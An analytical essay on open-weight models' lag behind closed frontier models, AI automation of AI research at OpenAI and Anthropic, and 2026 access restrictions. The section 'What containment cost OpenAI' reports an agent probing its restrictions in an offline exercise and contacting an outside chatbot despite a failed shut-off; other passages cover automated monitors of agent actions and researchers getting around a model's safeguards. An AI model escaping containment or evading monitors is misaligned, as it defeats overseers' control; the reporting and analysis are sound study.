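A single benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, stops being useful once the best models get almost everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

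predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent), and s sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer fits all the values together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. If the same models score 90 per cent on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another, the second must be harder. Having results for the same models on different benchmarks lets researchers compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

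According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. An 8-point gap does not mean an 8 per cent gap, and its effect on a benchmark score depends on how well the weaker model does. If s were 0.1 (an invented value), a model 8 points ahead would score 69 per cent on a benchmark where the weaker model scored 50 per cent, but 95 per cent where the weaker model scored 90 per cent.

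*Messier* (2026) ranks 74 models in a similar order using a different collection of benchmark results. The rank correlation is 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This agreement supports lags in months better than gaps in points, because a lag depends only on which closed model first did as well as the open-weight one, while a gap also depends on how far apart the scale puts the models.

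### Three months, four months or six

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the strongest models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), or 7 points on the index. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model.

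Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, for January to May 2026. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed its method. For each day in the period, it now compared the best open-weight model available with earlier closed models.

They also counted a statistical tie as catching up. They resampled the benchmark results many times, and an open-weight model counted as tied if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they required a higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months. Under the tie rule, having few test results makes a model's score more uncertain, which makes a tie easier and the measured lag shorter.

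Six months seems the better estimate. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months. GPT-5.5 also scores 8 points higher than GPT-5, and OpenAI released it eight and a half months later.

The measured lag can depend on how catching up is defined, even for a single model. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind OpenAI's o1-preview by Raschka's method. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the lag at eight and a half months, because only an improved version of R1, released four months later, matched o1-preview on the paper's selection of tests.

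Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. In their data, open-weight models take about half as long to catch up in each cycle as in the one before. The latest cycle began with models that could work reliably as agents, and open-weight models caught up in 4.8 to 6 months. But there have been only three cycles, and the researchers chose the models and tests for each by judgement, so the halving could easily be a coincidence.

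### Hacking

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trailed the strongest models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. A full attack on one of these networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

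The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same models that month and reported a similar lag in *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In October 2026, Barry examined the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of the Epoch index that includes hacking benchmarks the general index leaves out (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

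| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| UK 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| US hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
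| Hacking version of the Epoch index | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.2 did worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. AISI also treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Still, an unsupervised AI would have to carry out long plans, so the seven-month figure is probably more relevant here.

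The institute also warned that its July results didn't predict how quickly open-weight models would match the leap in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. Their finding also doesn't show that the two models are equally good at building attacks.

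### Public and private tests

The estimates vary most with whether developers can see the benchmark questions. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The lag is measured from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open-weight model does.

The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily on tasks that resemble public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, assumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American developers do, but describes their models as genuinely strong. It notes that open-weight models are very far behind on a few tests that use unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

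Private tests also have problems, some of which exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set the models up badly. OpenAI also had some access to one of the supposedly private benchmarks.

The American government's results, from CAISI, show a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 6 percentage points below GPT-5.5 on a public benchmark of code repair, but 36 points below it on a private one in which models translate programs between programming languages. The gap with Claude Opus 4.8 widened much less, from 12 points on the public test to 19 on the private one. The private test was also harder for every model, and a hard test separates strong models that would all score near the top of an easy one. GLM-5.2's developer claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on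 the private test it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6.

The choice of tests also affects trends. In June, Dborin (2026) calculated in *Prediction* that the lag on one popular index would reach zero on 3 December if the trend continued. He didn't believe it would, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind on a related index.

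These results suggest that open-weight models trail released closed models by about three to seven months on familiar tasks and perhaps eight to ten months on unfamiliar ones. The longer lag seems more relevant to a struggle with a superintelligence, because such a struggle would involve many problems that no benchmark covers.

### What a month is worth

A lag in months says little about an advantage until one knows how fast AI is improving. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. If time horizons double at a steady rate, the leader's horizon is longer than the follower's by a factor of

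2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table compares this with a slower pace and with a hypothetical case in which automated research cuts the doubling time to one month.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 8 |
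| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 | 128 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 6.9 | 1,024 |

The leader's advantage can therefore grow even if the lag stays at four months. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6 months, the advantage rises from 1.5-fold to 2.2-fold. To keep it at 1.5-fold, the follower would have to cut its lag to about two months.

Even when the ratio between two models' time horizons stays the same, the difference in hours grows as the horizons lengthen. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months and the leader can do eight-hour tasks. A follower four months behind can do 3.7-hour tasks. A year later, the leader can do 81-hour tasks and the follower 37-hour tasks, so the difference has grown from about half a working day to more than a working week. On the Epoch index, which has recently risen in a straight line, a constant four-month lag would keep the difference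 at the same number of points.

The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that open-weight models trail closed models by 4.4 months in time horizon. Mozilla calculates that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about a year. But if closed models' horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months, the gap is growing. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

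Time horizons are a limited measure of capability, partly because they depend on how much computing power the tester allows. *The Decoder's AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study of AI hacking ability by the safety research company Lyptus Research, which put open-weight models 5.7 months behind the frontier. When the researchers let GPT-5.3-Codex process ten million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the study's rate of progress, the frontier would take about ten months to improve that much. An actor with plenty of hardware may therefore get more from a slightly older model than an actor with less hardware gets from the newest.

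The 50 per cent success rate is also low for work without supervision. A model that succeeds half the time at eight-hour tasks would complete ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, unless it could notice and fix its mistakes. And the tasks come mostly from programming and similar fields, where a tester can check the answer, so a model might complete much longer programming jobs than its rival and be no better at diplomacy or running a factory.

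Above all, nobody knows how much power over other people a lead in task length gives. A 2.2-fold lead might bring slightly better products, or it might bring control of every network. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's imagined contest between level 30 and level 15 raises the same problem, because nobody knows how many doublings make up a level.

### Unreleased models and distillation

These lags start on the day a developer released or announced a closed model, but the developer's staff have it earlier. scaling01 points out that Anthropic employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training ended. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.

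If Anthropic had also finished training Fable 5.1 about 114 days before release, then on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been nearly seven months behind the company's internal work instead of three. Developers spend part of such a delay finishing and testing the model, so they can't use it fully from the first day. A developer could also stop releasing its best models, in which case the lag that outsiders measure would shrink while the real lag grew.

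Some of the catching up may depend on the leader's own products. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, either by teaching it to give similar answers to a large number of questions or by having the stronger model grade its work. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced such efforts to Chinese developers.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation helps. Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, although American developers have more computing power. Widespread distillation could explain this, but scaling01 also suggests that following a known path is easier than finding one, and that Chinese developers may be training for the abilities the index measures. *Interconnects' GLM-5.3* gives more credit to skill. GLM's developer, Z.ai, has worked on this line of models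 since 2021, longer than almost anyone else in the industry.

A leader can prevent most distillation by refusing to sell access to its best model, but it can't stop a rival's own research that way. In Gan's copying model, 81 per cent of the follower's progress came from copying at first. If half of that copying were distillation and the leader cut it off, the follower's progress would drop by about 40 per cent. Researchers measured lags while the leading companies were selling access to most of their best models, so a leader that kept its superintelligence secret could expect a longer lead than these measurements suggest.

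### Computing power

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights also needs hardware to run them. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. Smaller models are easier to run but weaker. On the index in Mozilla's report, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 below. *Epoch AI's Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

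A follower can train a competitive model with far less computing power than the leader used. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capabilities index after training that took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. GPT-5 had scored 150 nearly six months earlier with about 11 times as many calculations, and xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147 with about 86 times as many. The computing figures for the two American models are speculative, but even if they are several times too high, Moonshot came close to the previous summer's best models with relatively little computing power.

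Running more copies of a model at the same time requires more hardware. At 64 chips per installation of Kimi K3, a research group with 640 chips could run only ten installations. Publishing the weights would not help the group catch up with a company that owned a thousand times as many chips.

Most AI computing power is in the United States and China, according to scaling01, and American developers have more of it than Chinese ones. Companies keep most details secret, including how big their models are and what they cost to run, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how many copies each company could run.

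Cheaper models partly make up for a shortage of hardware. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so the same budget would pay for nearly twice as many runs with GLM-5.2. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19, but it didn't get as far as an older, mid-range Claude model. These figures are based on advertised prices, which may be lower because a company accepts a smaller profit rather than because its model needs fewer chips. The savings also look small compared with a thousandfold difference in hardware.

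### Which kinds of access are spreading

Use through a service is spreading fastest of the four kinds of access. Mozilla estimates that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, according to *Business Standard's Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. That 3.7-fold yearly fall is slower than the ten-fold yearly fall in cost that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, but it is enough for almost any business to afford last year's abilities. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, were open-weight. A customer who loses access to an open-weight model can often find another company that runs it, which isn't possible with a closed model that only its developer controls.

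Access to model weights is also spreading, with a delay of several months. Anyone can download models that would have been at the public frontier earlier in the same year, and the developers can't take them back. Many people can't run the largest of these models themselves, so in practice they also depend on a hosting company.

There is less evidence about computing power, but nothing here suggests that it is spreading in the same way. The best open-weight models have grown so large that running one takes dozens of chips, and whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies of any model, including models that others publish.

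Access to unreleased models is still limited almost entirely to their developers and the outsiders they choose. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, this kind of access matters more than any other, because a company could use each new model to build the next before anyone outside had seen the earlier one. At a one-month doubling time, even the six weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement would amount to a factor of nearly three.

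## Company records: how much AI research runs without people

If a lead in AI begins to compound, it will probably do so inside a company. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their research AI now does, and METR reported on 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. These records are fairly good evidence on the argument's third premise, that AI speeds up its own development, but much weaker evidence on the second, that removing people adds speed.

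### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons come from a method that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. The curve for each model has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, H is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the success rate is 50 per cent. If b is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

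The 3.6-month doubling time comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as its exact length, which leaves out everyone who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this and for other uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

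A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that AI has almost as much trouble with a two-minute task as with a 30-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this casts more doubt on the early part of METR's trend than on the latest doublings.

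Tasks with checkable answers are also the easiest to train on. METR added some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Choosing what to research next is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program, so a model with a 27-hour time horizon may still need a person to choose the right task for it.

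### What the companies' own agents do

OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* estimates how many of the tasks the company's researchers hand to its agents are completed without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's type of curve, drawn through these figures, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubles every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. On the same curves, however, the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very little to draw a curve through, and both 80 per cent figures lie far outside the measured range.

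Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar result from OpenAI's more detailed data. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam puts the task length at which 80 per cent of attempts succeed at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Benchmark estimates are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap may arise because METR times good programmers who are not specialists in each task. A specialist can be up to ten times faster, which would leave a roughly threefold gap to be explained by the messiness of real work.

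The averages also hide large differences between jobs. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026). Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to scale up.

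Anthropic instead measures the share of research work that AI leads, which its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put at 26 per cent in August 2026. It uses a scale designed by Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area by August.

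The 26 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate. Its models rated the work from internal messages and documents, and a model might overrate work done by another copy of itself. But the same method gave less than 1 per cent six months earlier, so a constant bias couldn't explain the rise.

### Output per person and the speed of progress

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which programming and analysis take 80 and running experiments takes 20. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, it takes eight days, but the experiments still take 20. The project now takes 28 days and is only 3.6 times as fast:

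total speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

Even if the programming took no time, the experiments would limit the speed-up to a factor of five. A company therefore can't assume that its research speed has increased as much as its engineers' output.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | Limit if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
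| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

By the same arithmetic, if the 26 per cent of work that Claude led had taken no time and nothing else had changed, Anthropic's research would have been 1.35 times as fast. Researchers can do better than this by changing how they work, for example by using the extra programming AI can do to plan fewer, better experiments, but they still need chips to run those experiments. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so the agents don't account for all of the increase.

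METR's study of Anthropic shows that AI can raise staff output much more than it speeds up progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and the rest no faster.

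The self-ratings are probably too high, though. METR called them very weak evidence because staff answered quick Slack polls without much thought. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's survey for its small sample and its framing, and warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

The estimate of a twofold speed-up rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the result that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Given other doubts, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The index could exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

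AI's share of the speed-up is harder to estimate. METR roughly puts it at 80 per cent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which means AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings are partly compatible, since money buys staff and experiments as well as training compute.

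OpenAI gives automation less credit for its progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the best guide to progress is how accurately a model predicts text. By that measure, OpenAI's progress sped up steeply in 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power. On OpenAI's capability index, its models gained 16.4 points in the year from August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gains 14 points a year. The two indexes use different benchmarks, but if they are roughly comparable, OpenAI was only about 17 per cent faster.

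AI is therefore very likely speeding up its own development at Anthropic, although it is much less certain that AI alone has doubled the pace. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended this partly by saying that other developers could use the details to go faster. If so, Anthropic is keeping secret something that rivals could copy, as the leader would in Kokotajlo's model of private ideas.

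### If AI did all of the research

Almost all of this speed-up comes from AI helping people. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether progress would keep speeding up under full automation, even if the number of chips stayed the same. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software again, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

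The result depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson argue that past improvements in algorithms are consistent with a value above 1.

RAND's model, which draws on their work, assumes that software efficiency doubles every six months today and that the doubling time starts at about six weeks after automation. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before, and software becomes 1,000 times as efficient in a little over nine months. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer, and the same gain takes about three years, compared with five at today's pace. Even the slower case would be a very large change, but it would give followers far more time to copy the leader.

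In a later paper with Tom Houlden, Davidson guessed that a software intelligence explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. These are judgements about something nobody has observed. Training a large model from scratch takes months and many experiments need a lot of computing power, but Eth and Davidson think developers could find ways around both limits. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the study.

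Forecasts of full automation have moved earlier since METR's report. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028, and it says the system would work under human supervision. Todd's extrapolation seems the least reliable, because the first quarter of the work that AI took over was probably the easiest.

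### What containment cost OpenAI

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking for obscure information in a training exercise that was supposed to be offline. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent probed its restrictions, reached an outside chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help with the task. People were nominally overseeing the agent, but the automatic shut-off failed and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, too late to prevent what it did.

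OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until 1 October. An earlier incident had led to a two-week pause in some training over the summer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades made after that incident had proved insufficient.

A leading company therefore paused for containment while it had close rivals, which the simplest race models would not predict. But the pause lasted only 11 days. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, they grow by about 7 per cent in that time. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, they would grow by about 29 per cent, and a leader with a rival two weeks behind might decide not to pause.

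Restrictions short of a full pause can reduce research even less. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure research environments because it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59 per cent. Researchers shifted freed chips to other models, whose computing power rose by 17 per cent. This offset about 85 per cent of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. However, work slowed on the strongest model, which matters most for a lead.

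Weak containment also causes delays. The two pauses add up to about 25 days. If a company lost 25 days of work in six months this way, looser controls would have to make the remaining work about 16 per cent faster to make up the lost time. OpenAI lost less than that, because much of its research continued during the pauses.

### The gain from dropping supervision

None of these records isolates the gain from dropping supervision. To measure it, a company could randomly assign similar tasks to agents with and without human approval, then compare how long each takes to produce a correct result, including any repairs. The published figures compare different months and different kinds of work. The people involved also do several jobs, choosing the tasks, helping agents that get stuck and checking the results.

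On long tasks, human help currently seems to be worth the delay it causes. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The agents might have recovered alone in some cases, but without people they would probably have completed fewer of these tasks.

Checking finished work saves time only if errors are common or take a long time to fix. Suppose a check takes half an hour, and an uncaught error adds three hours of work later. Skipping the check then saves time only if the agent makes such errors less than one time in six. OpenAI's agents, with success rates of 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks and 79 per cent on monitoring training runs, would not be reliable enough to justify skipping the check under these hypothetical figures. If agents became reliable enough, skipping it would save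 time, and a company might not notice exactly when that happened.

Automated systems have already taken over much of the work of approving individual actions. In August, Anthropic's busiest internal platform ran about 30,000 agents at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. People at Anthropic therefore supervise mostly by setting tasks and judging results, so removing human approval of each step would bring little further gain.

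irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report, says OpenAI's machine monitoring uses up to about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it checks. Without monitoring, the same chips could run at most about 20 per cent more agents, and research would speed up by less than that if experiments were the slowest step.

Human review slows a project proportionally more as AI gets faster, as in the earlier example of two companies, but experiments limit the effect. In the 100-day project, suppose that five of the 20 days that AI can't shorten are human review and the other 15 are experiments. Before automation, dropping review makes the project about 5 per cent faster. Once AI has cut the other 80 days to eight, dropping review makes it 22 per cent faster, and if those eight days shrink to nothing, the gain rises to 33 per cent.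 The gap between the two companies reached 31-fold only because nothing except review slowed the AI down.

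## Events of 2026: what followed when access was restricted or spread

Companies decide how closely people supervise their AI, and usually also who else may use it. In 2026 the American government began to take part in decisions about access, while cheap models and resold access let more attackers use capable AI. No actor had a superintelligence, so the year's events can't test the whole argument, but they offer evidence on parts of it, such as how well defenders use a head start and how fast a government can intervene.

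### A model for fifty organisations

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not put on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic had no safeguards that it trusted to stop customers from using such a model for attacks.

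Anthropic therefore gave access to defenders first. Eleven partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software could also use the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic, a single private company, knew of these serious flaws in software that almost everyone uses before it reported them. Such knowledge resembles the covert capabilities in Pimpale's analysis, which work only while others don't know about them. Anthropic gave up much of that advantage by reporting the flaws so that others could fix them. Its decision is good evidence about its intentions but little evidence about what a hostile owner could have done, since governing a country takes much more than breaking into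 computers.

Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to an update to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, but progress there was much slower.

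| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Known to have a fix | 75 |

Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had a known fix. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted flaws of every severity and found 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or 6 per cent. Both figures are early. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Businesses repairing their own code did much better, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model that anyone could buy.

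Anthropic expected that about 3,900 of the open-source flaws would turn out to be serious. In the 45 days after the announcement, 75 were fixed, and at that rate fixing them all would take more than six years. The pace probably rose, but the defenders' head start was short, because the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks about five months after the announcement. A central question in the earlier debate about *AI 2027* was how long defenders need to install their protections. Here defenders had the better AI before attackers did, but installing the protections still slowed them down.

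On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, the 200 or so with access would be 0.2 per cent of them. The company chose them well, since fixing a flaw in a widely used program protects all its users, but everyone else had to wait for the fixes to reach them.

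Anthropic also predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, only 80 days after the Mythos announcement, and it did about as well as Mythos Preview on one benchmark of building attacks. A company that withholds a dangerous model can therefore give defenders some extra time, but how much depends largely on how soon its rivals catch up.

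### The government steps in

The White House issued an executive order on the day Anthropic expanded its programme. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, would decide which models qualified. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and choose those partners with officials. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

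The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that it couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute to support it. But the government already had the power to control exports, and it used that power ten days later.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including those who worked for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it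 cut off every customer from both models.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the directive took Fable 5 away from a very large number of ordinary users without preventing attackers from finding those flaws. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and officials may have had reasons they didn't share.

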